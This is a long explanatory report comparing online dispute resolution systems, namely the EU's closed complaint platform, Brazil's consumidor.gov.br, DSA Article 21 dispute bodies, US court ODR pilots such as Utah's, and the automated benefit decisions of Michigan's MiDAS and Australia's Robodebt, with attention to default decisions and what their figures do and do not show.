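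Nearly all complaints filed on the European Union's online dispute resolution platform ended with the trader and never reached a dispute body. *Regulation (EU) 2024/3228* (2024), which abolished the platform, reports that it had two to three million visitors a year, that few of them filed a complaint, and that traders replied positively to only 2 percent of complaints. About 200 cases a year reached a dispute body, which implies roughly 10,000 complaints a year.

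The platform may have helped more people than the 2 percent figure indicates, because that figure covers only traders who agreed to use a dispute body. A shop that received the painter's complaint could simply refund her. According to the Kluwer Mediation Blog, many buyers and sellers went on settling their disputes directly.

The duty to link to the EU platform brought people to the website but gave traders no reason to respond to complaints. A shop that agreed to use a dispute body took on extra work and the risk of losing, while a shop that ignored the complaint lost nothing on the platform. The complaints probably also concerned the least willing traders, because a shop that cared about its customers would often have refunded the customer when she first wrote to it. A trader's silence ended the case on the EU platform, whereas in British Columbia a respondent who stays silent risks a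 default decision that a court will enforce.

Even if an AI adjudicator had decided all 200 cases instantly and without a mistake, the other 98 percent of complaints would still not have progressed.

When the European Commission consulted the public about the platform in late 2022, only 5 percent of the consumers who responded had used it. People who answer a consultation on dispute resolution probably know more about such services than the average shopper, so the share of all shoppers who had used it was likely lower. Most respondents wanted the Commission to improve the platform substantially or close it.

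The platform stopped taking complaints on March 20, 2025 and closed on July 20. According to heise online's *EU online dispute resolution platform to be switched off in July*, traders had to keep displaying the link until the platform closed, even though the link had already stopped working.

The EU's list of online public services now points to a list of approved dispute bodies instead of the platform. The painter has to choose one and contact it herself. In 2023 the Commission also proposed a new digital tool and other reforms, which the Parliament and the member states were still considering in May 2025. One proposal would require a company that refused to comply with a dispute body's decision to give written reasons. That would be a stronger duty than posting a link, but it would apply only after a decision, and hardly any complaints on the old platform reached one.

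### Brazil's consumidor.gov.br

Consumidor.gov.br is a free public website where Brazilians can complain directly to companies. It opened in June 2014, and Senacon, the justice ministry's national consumer secretariat, runs it. Local consumer agencies, prosecutors, public defenders, courts and regulators help monitor the complaints.

The Ministério da Justiça e Segurança Pública explains the procedure in its 2024 bulletin. Suppose a phone company keeps billing the painter after she cancels her contract, a common complaint on the site. She first checks that the company has joined, because she can't use the site against one that hasn't. The company then has up to 10 days to reply. She can comment on the reply, mark the complaint as resolved or unresolved, and rate the service. No official takes part, and no person or program decides who is right. If the company refuses to pay her back, she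 has to take the dispute elsewhere.

More than 1,500 companies have joined. Most did so voluntarily, but in 2024 the government made membership compulsory for sports betting and online gaming companies.

The latest annual totals found are for 2024. Consumers and companies closed 1,414,218 complaints that year, and companies took seven days on average to reply. The resolution rate was 82.32 percent, although it varied by industry:

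| Industry, 2024 | Resolution rate |
|---|---|
| Telecommunications | 89.4% |
| Airlines | 86.8% |
| Banks, lenders and card companies | 84.0% |
| Online shops | 80.9% |
| Health insurance plans | 78.2% |
| Travel and accommodation | 62.8% |

The bulletin does not give the share of complaints that companies answered.

Brazil's platform resolved 82 percent of complaints, counting any outcome that satisfied the customer, while European traders agreed to use a dispute body in only 2 percent. The two rates are not directly comparable because they measure different outcomes and cover different sets of companies. A European could complain about any online trader, including one that had never heard of the platform, but a Brazilian can complain only about companies on the site, most of which chose to be there.

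Still, companies on the Brazilian site have a reason to answer. The site publishes results for individual companies, so a traveller can compare two airlines before buying a ticket. The ministry believes this encourages companies to compete on service. Regulators and prosecutors can also see the results, and some companies may fear action by these officials more than losing customers. The figures don't show how much each pressure matters.

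#### Who says that a complaint is resolved

On consumidor.gov.br the customer reports whether the company resolved the complaint, so the company can't improve its score by declaring the matter closed. But some customers never report, and the resolution rate depends on how the ministry counts their complaints, which it does not explain in its bulletin. Suppose 100 people complain, 50 report back, and 32 of those say the complaint was resolved. If the ministry counts only those 50 complaints, the resolution rate is 64 percent. If it also counts the other 50 as resolved, the rate is 82 percent.

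Even a complete set of ratings would measure satisfaction, as eBay's surveys did, rather than whether outcomes were correct. The painter might accept half of what the phone company owes her and mark her complaint as resolved because she is tired of pursuing it. Another customer might mark his complaint as unresolved even though the company was right to bill him.

The total number of complaints is also hard to interpret. The ministry attributes part of the increase in 2024 to two debt renegotiation campaigns. Someone who asks a bank for easier terms may have no legal claim against it, so the 1.4 million complaints include some in which nobody had broken a rule.

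The complaint data may be as valuable as the individual results. In 2024 people filed 48,062 complaints about payroll loans and related credit cards for people on social security benefits. These made up 21 percent of the complaints from people over 61. Senacon (2025) reports that in 2025 a congressional inquiry into the benefits system asked for the number, content and resolution rate of complaints about fraudulent or irregular loans of this kind since 2015. A lender could refund everyone who complained, keep a high resolution rate and go on making irregular loans to people who didn't notice. Investigators can find such a pattern only if somebody keeps the complaints together. The EU, by contrast, deleted all the case data on its platform when the platform closed.

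### Private bodies that review social media decisions

Under Article 21 of the Digital Services Act, a user can ask a certified private body to review Instagram's decision to delete a post, suspend an account or leave up something the user reported.

Software often makes the decision that the user is contesting. HateAid's *Rights without reach* (2025) describes the German group's tests of how platforms handle illegal posts. In 2024 TikTok took exactly 30 minutes to process 62 percent of the reports it decided, which suggests that software was deciding them.

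To be certified, a dispute body applies to the digital services regulator in the EU country where it is based. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists the conditions. The body must be independent of platforms and users, have expertise in the relevant law or platform rules, and pay its members in a way that does not depend on who wins. It must also publish fair rules of procedure. A certificate is valid throughout the EU for up to five years, and the regulator can revoke it.

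A certificate may cover only certain platforms, languages or kinds of content. For example, Germany's regulator allowed User Rights, a body in Berlin, to add Facebook and Pinterest in June 2025, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Activity report 2025* (2026). There were nine certified bodies in April 2026 and eleven by September.

The dispute body has 90 days to decide, or 180 in complex cases, according to the Czech regulator CTU's page *Out-of-court dispute settlement body*. The decision does not bind the platform, and the user can still go to court.

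#### How the user's fee fell to zero

The system grew partly out of a laboratory experiment. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) describes how the researchers Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec recreated content moderation as a game in 2018 and 2019. Players could pay a significant fee to challenge a platform's decision before an outside body, whose ruling was binding. The platform refunded the fee and paid the dispute body only if the challenge succeeded. Platforms made more accurate decisions under these rules.

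Unlike the experiment, the final law makes decisions non-binding and the user's fee optional and nominal. Lawmakers made the decisions non-binding because critics feared that binding ones would privatise the courts. Competition then eliminated the fee, because users can choose any body that covers their dispute, and a body that charges them loses cases to one that doesn't. The Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin announced a fee of five euros but never charged it, and an Italian body dropped its ten-euro fee. Hungary's body charged about ten euros until its regulator abolished the fee in March 2026.

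According to Sullivan and colleagues, platforms now pay whether they win or lose. This weakens their incentive to be accurate. Suppose a body charges a platform 100 euros per case and 100 users complain. Under the experiment's rules, the platform would pay 5,000 euros if it had been wrong in 50 cases and 1,000 euros if it had been wrong in 10. Under the current rules, it pays 10,000 euros either way. A platform that makes fewer mistakes may attract fewer complaints, so it still has some incentive to be accurate, but it also pays for complaints with no merit.

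The dispute bodies have an incentive problem too. Their members' pay must not depend on who wins, but a body earns more if it attracts more cases, and users may prefer one that usually sides with them. ICANN's domain name dispute process has the same weakness. A regulator could reduce the problem by assigning cases to suitable bodies in turn, as eBay did.

Sullivan and colleagues write from the perspective of the Digital Trust and Safety Partnership, which technology companies set up and which has an interest in lower costs. Google, Meta and TikTok used the partnership's position paper to warn of abuse and rising costs, according to MLex's *Online platforms warn EU content-dispute system at risk of abuse, needs clarity* (2025). The argument about incentives holds regardless of who makes it, but nobody has yet shown that free filing has made the dispute bodies' decisions worse.

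#### Winning because the platform sent nothing

The Appeals Centre covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. It asks the platform for the disputed post, and its staff judge whether the platform followed its own rules. If the platform doesn't send the post within 30 days, the Centre may issue a default decision in the user's favour.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026. The centre received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible. It made 10,285 decisions, which took 65 days on average. It ruled for the user by default in 7,378 of them, or 72 percent. In the cases it reviewed, it overturned the platform's decision 1,714 times and upheld it 1,193 times.

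The centre overturned 59 percent of the decisions it reviewed, or 88 percent if default decisions count as reversals. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society included defaults when it reported that the centre had overturned over three-quarters of its first 1,500 cases. A default decision shows only that the platform did not supply the evidence, so the platform's original decision may have been right.

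The missing evidence matters most to people who have lost their accounts:

| What the user contested | Eligible disputes | Decisions after reviewing the content | Overturned after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspended account | more than 5,000 | fewer than 150 | 35% |
| Removed post | about 2,000 | nearly 600 | 52% |
| Reported post left up | nearly 5,000 | more than 2,100 | 63% |

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, supplied the content in fewer than 100 of over 4,600 disputes about suspended accounts. According to Appeals Centre Europe, platforms sometimes said they couldn't find the post, or sent only the user's profile description. Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* reports that YouTube at first sent nothing, and that the centre could decide only 29 of 343 eligible YouTube disputes up to August 2025. YouTube has since signed a data-sharing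 agreement and begun to send content.

Other bodies have the same difficulty. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that User Rights made 66 percent of its decisions on restricted content without the information it needed for a full review. Austria's body, RTR, had trouble in about 44 percent of its admissible cases because platforms made it complete a complicated registration process. Some User Rights staff co-wrote the article, but RTR's experience and the Appeals Centre's figures are consistent with the User Rights figure.

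An AI adjudicator could issue default decisions in seconds, but it would need to see what a user had posted to judge whether Instagram was right to suspend the account. Faster decisions would not help suspended users much unless platforms also supplied that evidence.

#### Why overturned cases are not a random sample

The 52 percent reversal rate for removed posts covers only the removals that users disputed, and most people whose posts really did break the rules have little reason to complain. The share of all removals that are wrong could therefore be much lower. Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts and is right about 99 percent of them. If 50 of the 1,000 users whose posts were wrongly removed complain, and 50 of the other 99,000 do too, the dispute body will overturn half of the cases it sees.

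Campaign groups also choose what to submit. Three groups that work against hate speech brought more than 1,000 of the roughly 2,160 reviewed cases about posts that platforms had left up. The Appeals Centre overturned the platform's decision in 68 percent of the groups' cases, which implies a rate of about 58 percent in the rest. The rate for the Slovak group digiQ was 84 percent. Such groups look for clear violations and may be good at finding them. Their cases can reveal a real weakness, such as poor moderation in Slovak, but they do not measure how common it is.

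Finally, the platforms influence which cases the centre can review. It ruled for the platform in about two-thirds of the account suspensions it examined, but it saw the content in fewer than 3 percent of those disputes. If platforms supplied the content mainly when they were confident, their true error rate would be higher than 35 percent. If they quietly restored the accounts of users with strong cases, the true rate could be lower.

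Data on platforms' own appeals have a similar bias. The European Commission counted 165 million internal appeals against moderation decisions in about two years, compared with the Appeals Centre's 24,000 disputes in one year. Platforms granted 30 percent of the internal appeals, but only a random sample of all moderation decisions would show how often platforms are wrong.

#### Who follows the decisions

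A Czech photographer complained in December 2025 that Facebook had removed an artistic nude even though the parts that Meta's rules forbid were blurred. The Appeals Centre recommended restoring the photo for adults, and Meta did so in March 2026. Another case concerned a video in which someone had used AI to alter a newsreader's words about the war in Ukraine. The centre found that the video broke TikTok's rules, but it was still online in mid-April.

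The centre does not know how often platforms comply with its decisions, because platforms do not report this consistently. It made roughly 700 decisions in favour of the three campaign groups and knows of only a handful that platforms carried out.

User Rights has better data. By its main measure, 64.9 percent of cases ended the way it recommended, with close to 90 percent at TikTok and about 13 percent at Meta. This overstates how often platforms gave way, because it includes cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform, which then had nothing to change. Counting only cases in which users got what they wanted, the figures were 69 percent at TikTok, 53 percent at LinkedIn and below 7 percent at Meta.

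To test the system, HateAid took 50 cases about posts it considered illegal to four dispute bodies between October 2024 and July 2025. Half were still undecided after 90 days. Malta's body, ADROIT, decided none of its 11 cases, and Austria's RTR decided one of 14. The bodies found 20 posts illegal and asked the platforms to remove them, and about 65 percent came down. HateAid stresses that its results are not representative. Its lawyers had picked posts that were very likely illegal.

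Thomas Hughes, who heads the Appeals Centre, argues in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* (2026) that non-binding decisions still matter because they reveal recurring problems that regulators can act on. The Act supports this argument by listing compliance with dispute bodies' decisions as one way for the largest platforms to reduce the risks they create. But a user who has lost her account gains little from helping to reveal a recurring problem, and other users benefit only if regulators act on it.

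#### Who can make the platforms cooperate

National regulators can withdraw a dispute body's certificate, but they can't use that power to make Meta send the body a missing post. Platforms must by law engage with dispute bodies in good faith. The Commission supervises the largest platforms and has used its powers in other areas. In December 2025 it fined X 120 million euros over its advertising records, researchers' access to data and a misleading verification system.

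The platforms must also publish how many disputes the bodies received and how often the platforms carried out the decisions. Outsiders can compare these figures with the bodies' own records. X reported no dispute proceedings between October 2024 and March 2025, but HateAid had filed two cases against it in that time, and ADROIT said it had forwarded one to X within the period.

So far the Commission has mostly studied and discussed the problem. In October 2026 it held a workshop with the largest platforms and national regulators. In November it published an outside study, the *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, which concluded that the system works but depends on clearer rules and better cooperation, including on sharing case information and carrying out decisions. On December 4 the Commission invited evidence for a wider review of the Act that will cover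 the dispute bodies, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026).

The review could lead to a more specific duty than good faith. For example, a platform that failed to supply the content by a deadline could have to restore the user's account until it did. The platform would then be worse off for not responding, as a respondent in British Columbia is. The duty would need exceptions, because some suspended accounts belong to fraudsters, who would otherwise get them back whenever a platform lost a file.

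## Court pilots in the United States

American state courts can enter a judgment against someone who never responds, which the EU's complaint platform could not do. Since 2013 many of them have moved minor cases online, mainly small claims, debts and traffic tickets. The software passes messages between the parties and fills in forms, while people make the decisions.

### What vendors sell and what courts decide

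A November 2017 survey found only three American courts using ODR, according to LawNext's *Utah Courts Begin Unique ODR Pilot Small Claims Cases Tomorrow* (2018). *Can Chatrooms Replace Courtrooms?* (2022), by the technology news site The Markup, reports more than 80. Most of those courts bought either Matterhorn, from the University of Michigan start-up Court Innovations, or Tyler Technologies' Modria, an offshoot of eBay's and PayPal's dispute systems.

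In a typical programme, the painter files her claim online and her customer gets a notice to register. If he registers, they negotiate in a chat, and a judge signs any agreement. The case normally goes back to a courtroom if he doesn't register or they can't agree.

The court chooses which cases go online, the wording of the summons and what happens to people who never register. The vendor supplies the software, and prices vary widely. Franklin County Municipal Court in Ohio paid less than 10,000 dollars a year, according to Big If True's *Some courts are using this online tool to end debt collection cases* (2020), while New Mexico paid 150,000 dollars for a statewide system. One Florida court dropped ODR because it could not afford the 25 dollars per party.

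The results that The Markup collected vary even more:

| Court | Cases | Settled or resolved online |
|---|---|---|
| Fort Collins, Colorado | Traffic, 2021 | 411 of 414 |
| San Joaquin County, California | Traffic, 2021 | 5,633 of 6,287 |
| Florida, 18th Circuit | All cases referred in 2021 | about 40% of 1,800 |
| Florida, 9th Circuit | Small claims pilot | 5% |
| New Mexico | Statewide system, 2019–2021 | 2.4% of 6,770 |
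| Stanislaus County, California | Small claims, second half of 2021 | 2 of 700 |

Only 19 of about 80 courts answered The Markup's survey, and courts with poor results had less reason to reply. Traffic cases probably did best because they are simple and the government is the other side, so only the driver has to decide to log in. In a small claim, the person who has to log in often doesn't want to pay.

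New Mexico's 2.4 percent is about 160 settlements. If the system ran for two years, each settlement cost the state about 1,850 dollars. Auditors called it "ineffective and inefficient". The state suspended the system in July 2021 and, as of 2022, had no plans to bring it back for small claims.

### Utah's 14-day deadline

Utah built its own platform and made it compulsory, launching it in September 2018, starting in West Valley City, a suburb of Salt Lake City. Under the Utah Supreme Court's *Standing Order No. 13* (2018), a plaintiff must register within seven days of filing, or the court dismisses the claim. The defendant must register within 14 days of receiving the summons. If the defendant misses that deadline, the plaintiff can ask the court for a default judgment. Either party can request an exemption if going online would be an undue hardship.

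Once both parties have registered, a human facilitator normally has two weeks to help them settle. If they can't, a judge holds a trial one to three weeks later. The justices expected this design to increase participation.

Butler, Mauet and colleagues (2020) report in *The Utah Online Dispute Resolution Platform* that only 36 percent of defendants logged in. When both sides joined, about half of the cases ended in a settlement or a voluntary dismissal, which works out to about 18 cases for every 100 defendants.

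The National Center for State Courts evaluated Utah's pilot. The pilot's goals included fewer defaults, more settlements and a more equal burden on first-time and repeat litigants, according to a summary published by ADRIC, a Canadian dispute resolution institute. The center's press release, *NCSC's evaluation shows potential for Utah's ODR project* (2020), reported that most cases finished five weeks sooner on average, that unresolved cases needed fewer in-person hearings, and that people often logged in outside court hours. It gave no figures for defaults or settlements.

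Faster cases do not always benefit defendants. Outside the online system, Utah's rules require the plaintiff to have the summons served at least 30 days before the trial, but a defendant in the online system can lose after 14 days. Suppose 100 cases used to take 60 days each, and 60 of them now end in a default after 25 days while the other 40 take as long as before. The average falls to 39 days, even though nobody has negotiated and no trial has come sooner.

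#### What happened to defaults

The most detailed figures on defaults come from The Markup's *Payday Lenders Are Big Winners in Utah’s Chatroom Justice Program* (2022), which compares two courts before and after each launched the new system. The West Valley City data cover the two years before the launch and the period from the launch to January 2021. Orem launched in August 2019, so its record under the new system is shorter, and its data lack the 11 months just before the launch.

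| Court and plaintiff | Default rate before | Default rate after |
|---|---|---|
| West Valley City, all cases | 43% | 59% |
| West Valley City, companies and other institutions | 46% | 62% |
| West Valley City, individuals | about 20% | about 20% |
| West Valley City, Action Rent to Own (payday lender) | 49% | 65% |
| Orem, all cases | 51% | 46% |
| Orem, Red Rock Financial (payday lender) | 72% | 62% |

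West Valley City would have issued 603 fewer default judgments at the old rate. The default judgment rate also rose among cases from a single lender, so a change in who was suing does not explain the increase.

Other causes are harder to rule out. The second period includes most of the pandemic's first year, when people had more trouble paying debts and perhaps less energy to deal with court papers. But Orem's default rate fell during the same pandemic. This contrast is a reason not to blame online filing alone, though nobody has explained why the two courts differed.

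#### A web address that nobody could type

In the summer of 2021, Samantha Thompson took out a payday loan from Action Rent to Own and fell behind on the payments. The summons she received two months later had no hearing date. The instruction to register online within 14 days was in the middle of the third of five pages. The web address was 55 characters long and case-sensitive, and the next page gave a different one. She missed the instruction. Four weeks later she learned that she owed $671.42 plus $324 in court fees, and the court ordered the company to take the money from her wages. The company had already filed 363 cases through the system.

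Utah's courts had known for a year that people had trouble typing the web address from the summons. In February 2020, Butler and colleagues watched eight people in Arizona, with backgrounds similar to those of typical borrowers, go through a mock debt case on their own phones while thinking aloud. In an earlier practice run, none of four people had managed to type the address. The researchers replaced it with a shorter one so the test could continue, but several of the eight still struggled with it.

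A test with eight people can find obstacles, such as an address that nobody can type, but it can't measure how many defendants lost because of them. The researchers also tested a redesign on eight other people, but the pandemic forced them to recruit from their own households, so the improvement is hard to judge.

The courts took about a year and a half to change the summons. The February 2022 version had a short address, a QR code and a phone number, but it still did not mention the online system until the third page, although the researchers had suggested putting it first. The Utah Judiciary's *Small Claims* page still warns defendants to type their names exactly as the summons spells them, even when the spelling is wrong.

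A debtor who misses the deadline also loses the best chance of a payment plan. In the chat, the two sides can agree on instalments. A judge at trial can decide only whether the defendant owes the money, and a defendant who does must pay all of it. Thompson said she would have liked to negotiate a plan.

### Do debt collectors gain the most?

Before the pandemic, legal aid groups in New York blocked ODR for consumer credit cases, arguing that it would create a "substantial imbalance of power" between lenders and poor defendants. Lenders file hundreds of cases and learn the system, while most borrowers see it once and have no lawyer. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Utah Is Using Data to Drive Debt Litigation Reform* (2022) reports that in Utah's debt and eviction cases in 2019, more than 88 percent of plaintiffs had a lawyer, compared with less than 4 percent of defendants.

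Chris Peterson, a law professor at the University of Utah, argues that the less each lawsuit costs, the more often high-interest lenders will sue. Colin Rule, then a vice president at Tyler Technologies, told the Pew Charitable Trusts that online systems might raise caseloads by 100 or 200 percent, which he thought courts could handle. Li found that internet courts in China did bring more lawsuits, but there is no similar estimate for Utah. Judge Brendan McCullagh, who oversees the West Valley City court, doubted that the system had encouraged lenders, because "they were doing it anyway". Five payday lenders filed 83 percent of his court's cases during the pilot.

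Misti Brunelle, who owns Action Rent to Own, thinks the system favours borrowers because they no longer have to miss work or find a babysitter. She says she has accepted payments as low as 10 dollars a month. She may be right about the borrowers who log in, but her company's default rate rose by 16 percentage points, so more of her borrowers lost without negotiating.

The evidence from West Valley City therefore supports the objection, but it does not show that online systems always help collectors. After Franklin County, Ohio, introduced ODR for tax cases, in which the government is the creditor, the default rate fell from 54 to 44 percent. That is also a simple before-and-after comparison based on the court's own data. Unlike Utah, though, Ohio did not automatically expose people to a default for failing to register.

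A default is also not necessarily a mistake, since many of these borrowers do owe the money. But it removes the chance to find out, for example, that the lender has added charges it had no right to. Checking a random sample of default judgments against the loan records would show how often that happens, but no such check from Utah has come to light.

### Michigan's tickets and warrants

Michigan began with cases that defendants had a reason to handle online. In 2013 the 14A District Court, which covers most of Washtenaw County, tried out Matterhorn for people with arrest warrants, according to the Ann Arbor Observer's *The Online Courthouse*. People with warrants may be afraid to walk into a courthouse, and Michigan had more than a million outstanding warrants, most for minor matters such as an unpaid fine. They and drivers with tickets can use Matterhorn to send a request at any hour, and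 police officers, prosecutors and judges respond.

The main study is J.J. Prescott's *Improving Access to Justice in State Courts with Platform Technology* (2017). Prescott, a law professor at the University of Michigan, examined many months of data from half a dozen courts that had adopted the software. He found that people resolved their cases and paid what they owed much faster, and he writes that default rates "plummet". HuffPost's *Two Technologies Create New Ways to Access Justice* reports that Washtenaw County's processing time fell from two months to seven and a half days.

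The direction of these results is believable because drivers no longer have to wait for a hearing date, but the size of the improvement is less certain. The courts chose to adopt the software and the drivers chose to use it, so some of the improvement may come from courts already keen to modernise and drivers keen to finish their cases.

The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Online Dispute Resolution Can Make Local Courts More Efficient* (2019) notes that Prescott also launched the company that sells Matterhorn. According to the ABA Journal's *Legal Rebels Profile*, the state court office had given his project access to court data. His financial interest is a good reason for the state to give the same data to researchers with no stake in the product, though it does not make the findings wrong.

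#### Two trials that went wrong

A randomised trial would avoid the bias that arises when the courts and drivers who choose ODR are already keen on it. Researchers at Harvard's Access to Justice Lab wanted to offer ODR to some people and not to others, but could not arrange it. Instead, they ran two trials that randomised who received encouragement to use it (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2023, *Online Dispute Resolution of Low-Level Court Proceedings*). One trial added information about the platform to some traffic citations, and the other sent some people a postcard.

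One of the trials enrolled only one person in several months. In the other, the postcards did not lead more people to use the platform, but people who got one were more likely to resolve their tickets, whether online or not. The effect was larger than in earlier studies of reminders. Danser and colleagues suspect that reminders work better where an online option exists. Testing this would require sending the same postcards in places without ODR. A court that wants fewer defaults could start by sending postcards, which need no new software.

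### What compulsory use achieved

Michigan later set up an optional system for small claims. Michelle Hilliker, who manages the state's Office of Dispute Resolution, estimated that the second party never registered in 65 percent of eligible cases. Often nobody had a correct email address for the defendant, and some plaintiffs had made one up. When both sides registered, about 54 percent of cases settled, compared with 70 to 75 percent of cases mediated in person.

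| For every 100 eligible cases | Utah (compulsory) | Michigan (optional) |
|---|---|---|
| Defendant registers | 36 | about 35 |
| Case ends by agreement | about 18, including voluntary dismissals | about 19 |
| Defendant does not register | Plaintiff can ask for a default judgment | Case can go to an ordinary hearing |

There is no sign that Utah's threat of losing automatically brought in more defendants, although the two states' cases differ and Michigan's numbers rest on one official's estimate. The threat couldn't influence defendants who never read it. Only 23 people had formally opted out of Utah's system by the time of the usability study, although almost two-thirds of defendants had not logged in.

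A compulsory platform can still give people other ways to respond. British Columbia's tribunal is also compulsory for most small claims, but people can respond by post or telephone, and the share of its small claims that end in a default or non-compliance decision has fallen to 22 percent. Utah could keep its platform and give anyone who fails to register a fresh notice and an ordinary hearing. If it instead let software issue default judgments on the fifteenth day, people like Thompson would still lose, and they would lose sooner.

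### Who can fix the software

Utah owns its code and has offered it to other courts without technical support, according to the National Center for State Courts' *Expressions of Interest Utah ODR*. Utah also let outside researchers test the platform and publish their findings. A court that rents its software may need the vendor's permission for such a test and the vendor's help to fix any problems found. When Florida tried ODR in six more courts, three withdrew because of technical problems.

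Utah owned its code but was still slow to correct mistakes. The worst known fault was on a paper summons, which a court controls regardless of who owns the software, and it took a year and a half to change. New Mexico rented its system but still suspended it, commissioned an independent audit and stopped using it for small claims. The Markup obtained that audit through a public records request, which sellers cannot use to get records from eBay.

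Courts that buy software also need to check how vendors measure success. Rule told the Pew Charitable Trusts that online resolutions took six days on average, compared with one to two months for many cases handled face to face. Collin County, Texas, used Modria for debts and small claims, and the Resolution Systems Institute, which studies court mediation, reported a settlement rate of 73 percent when both sides used the platform. Both figures leave out people who never logged in. A court could require the vendor, by contract, to supply records that let it follow everyone who received a summons.

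The Utah Judiciary now lists 48 justice courts that use its ODR system, up from 29 in early 2022. It still tells defendants that they will "lose automatically" if they don't register within 14 days. Because the courts joined at different times, researchers could compare them as Li compared Chinese cities, and learn whether West Valley City or Orem was the exception. No such evaluation, and no randomised trial of court ODR, appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026.

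## Automated benefit decisions in Michigan and Australia

When a borrower in Utah misses the 14-day deadline, the lender still has to ask a court for a default judgment. Two benefit agencies removed that step and let software decide against people who did not answer. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's MiDAS system labeled tens of thousands of people as unemployment benefit cheats and fined them. From 2015, Australia's Robodebt scheme used tax records to calculate that people had been overpaid benefits, and demanded the money back. Both systems used fixed rules rather than AI.

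Each agency ruled on its own claim for money and could then collect by seizing tax refunds, so neither was a neutral tribunal. The painter who says her customer owes her 400 dollars has to persuade a tribunal that gains nothing if she wins. A government trying to cut spending gains from a rule that finds too many debts, so these cases are poor evidence of how long an independent tribunal would keep such a rule. The procedure is still relevant because both agencies relied on a notice, a deadline, a default decision and a right of appeal, and an AI adjudicator for small claims would need all four.

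### Michigan's fraud findings

MiDAS cost $52 million, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*. Government Technology reports that MiDAS ran without human backup from October 1, 2013, to August 7, 2015, and decided cases dating back to 2007.

The system looked for mismatches between what people had told the unemployment agency and other records, such as the wages their employers had reported. Many mismatches arose innocently because employers report wages by the quarter but people claim benefits by the week. Suppose the painter earns 5,200 dollars in the first four weeks of a quarter, loses her job and claims benefits for the other nine. Her wages average 400 dollars a week over all 13 weeks, so she seems to have hidden a job while claiming. When the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017) reviewed cases in which its staff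 had played some part, averaged quarterly wages accounted for 72 percent of the findings it reversed.

In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court described the next steps. The software sent the claimant a questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether she had intentionally given false information. The questionnaire often went to an online account she had no reason to open after her benefits ended. If she did not answer within ten days, the software issued a finding of fraud against her. She then had 30 days to appeal, and the penalty could be four times the sum in dispute.

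British Columbia's tribunal also treats a failure to respond as a reason to find someone liable, but only for the debt. Michigan also treated it as proof of intent, which people who never saw the question could not have admitted. The second notice was little better than the first. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified the people it accused, so they missed the deadline to appeal.

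#### Which cases the 93 percent covers

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the system had been wrong 93 percent of the time. That figure covers only part of the caseload. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) gives the numbers behind it: the agency had re-examined 22,427 of 53,633 cases and found no fraud in 20,965. These were cases that the software had decided alone. Other reviews produced other rates:

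| Cases | Number | Fraud findings that did not stand |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals, in the auditor's report of February 2016 | not given | 92% |
| Software decided alone, reviewed in 2016 | 22,427 | 93% |
| Staff had some part, reviewed by May 2017 | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| All penalised cases without an appeal, reviewed by August 2017 | 62,784 | about 70% |

The last row is the best overall measure because the agency reviewed every case from those two years that involved the computer, led to a penalty and was not appealed. MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017) reports that the cases involved 49,910 people. The agency was reviewing its own work, but it had little reason to exaggerate its mistakes. A reversal does not prove the person was entitled to the money, since an overpayment can be an honest mistake.

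The third row is relevant to AI adjudicators that draft decisions for a person to approve. Findings that involved staff were wrong far less often than those the software made alone, but almost half were still wrong. What the agency called "some level of staff involvement" could mean a proper investigation or a single click. The agency also did not assign cases to staff at random, so the difference between the two rates does not measure how much staff involvement reduced errors.

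#### Refunds and lawsuits

In August 2015 the agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases. In February 2017 it settled a federal lawsuit with an agreement that wrote this and later changes into its rules. That July the state dropped criminal charges against 186 people, according to WXYZ, a Detroit television station. In August the agency said it was refunding 20.8 million dollars.

People who wanted compensation waited longer. Grant Bauserman and others sued in 2015, and in October 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million. A judge gave final approval on January 29, 2024 (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). About 3,000 people share the money and get back more than the agency took from them (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024). By its own count, the agency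 had wrongly accused about 40,000 people because of errors. The settlement covers only those who lost money without a chance to be heard (Michigan Public, 2023).

### How Robodebt turned a year's pay into a debt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Suppose the painter lives in Australia and earns 13,000 dollars from a building firm between July and December. She has no work from January to June, claims benefits and correctly reports no earnings. The tax office's record shows 13,000 dollars for the financial year, which runs from July to June. Robodebt's software would have divided that sum by 26, so she would appear to have earned 500 dollars every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing.

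To see what this does to her benefits, take an invented rule under which she may earn 100 dollars a fortnight freely and then loses 50 cents of benefit for each further dollar. The software would calculate

13 fortnights × 0.50 × (500 − 100) = 2,600 dollars

of overpayment. An automatic 10 percent penalty raises the demand to 2,860 dollars, although she owes nothing. If the firm had told the tax office that she worked only from July to December, the software would have spread her pay over those months and found no debt. But employers did not have to give dates more exact than the financial year.

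#### What software took over

The tax office and the benefits department had compared records for years. Before 2015, a mismatch only prompted an investigation. Each year, staff picked the roughly 20,000 most suspicious files, contacted the people concerned and, if necessary, asked their employers for details. Under Robodebt, the department planned 866,857 reviews covering three financial years, according to the official inquiry's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). Software matched the records and prompted people to explain any difference online. If they didn't respond or couldn't explain the difference, the software averaged their income and raised a debt.

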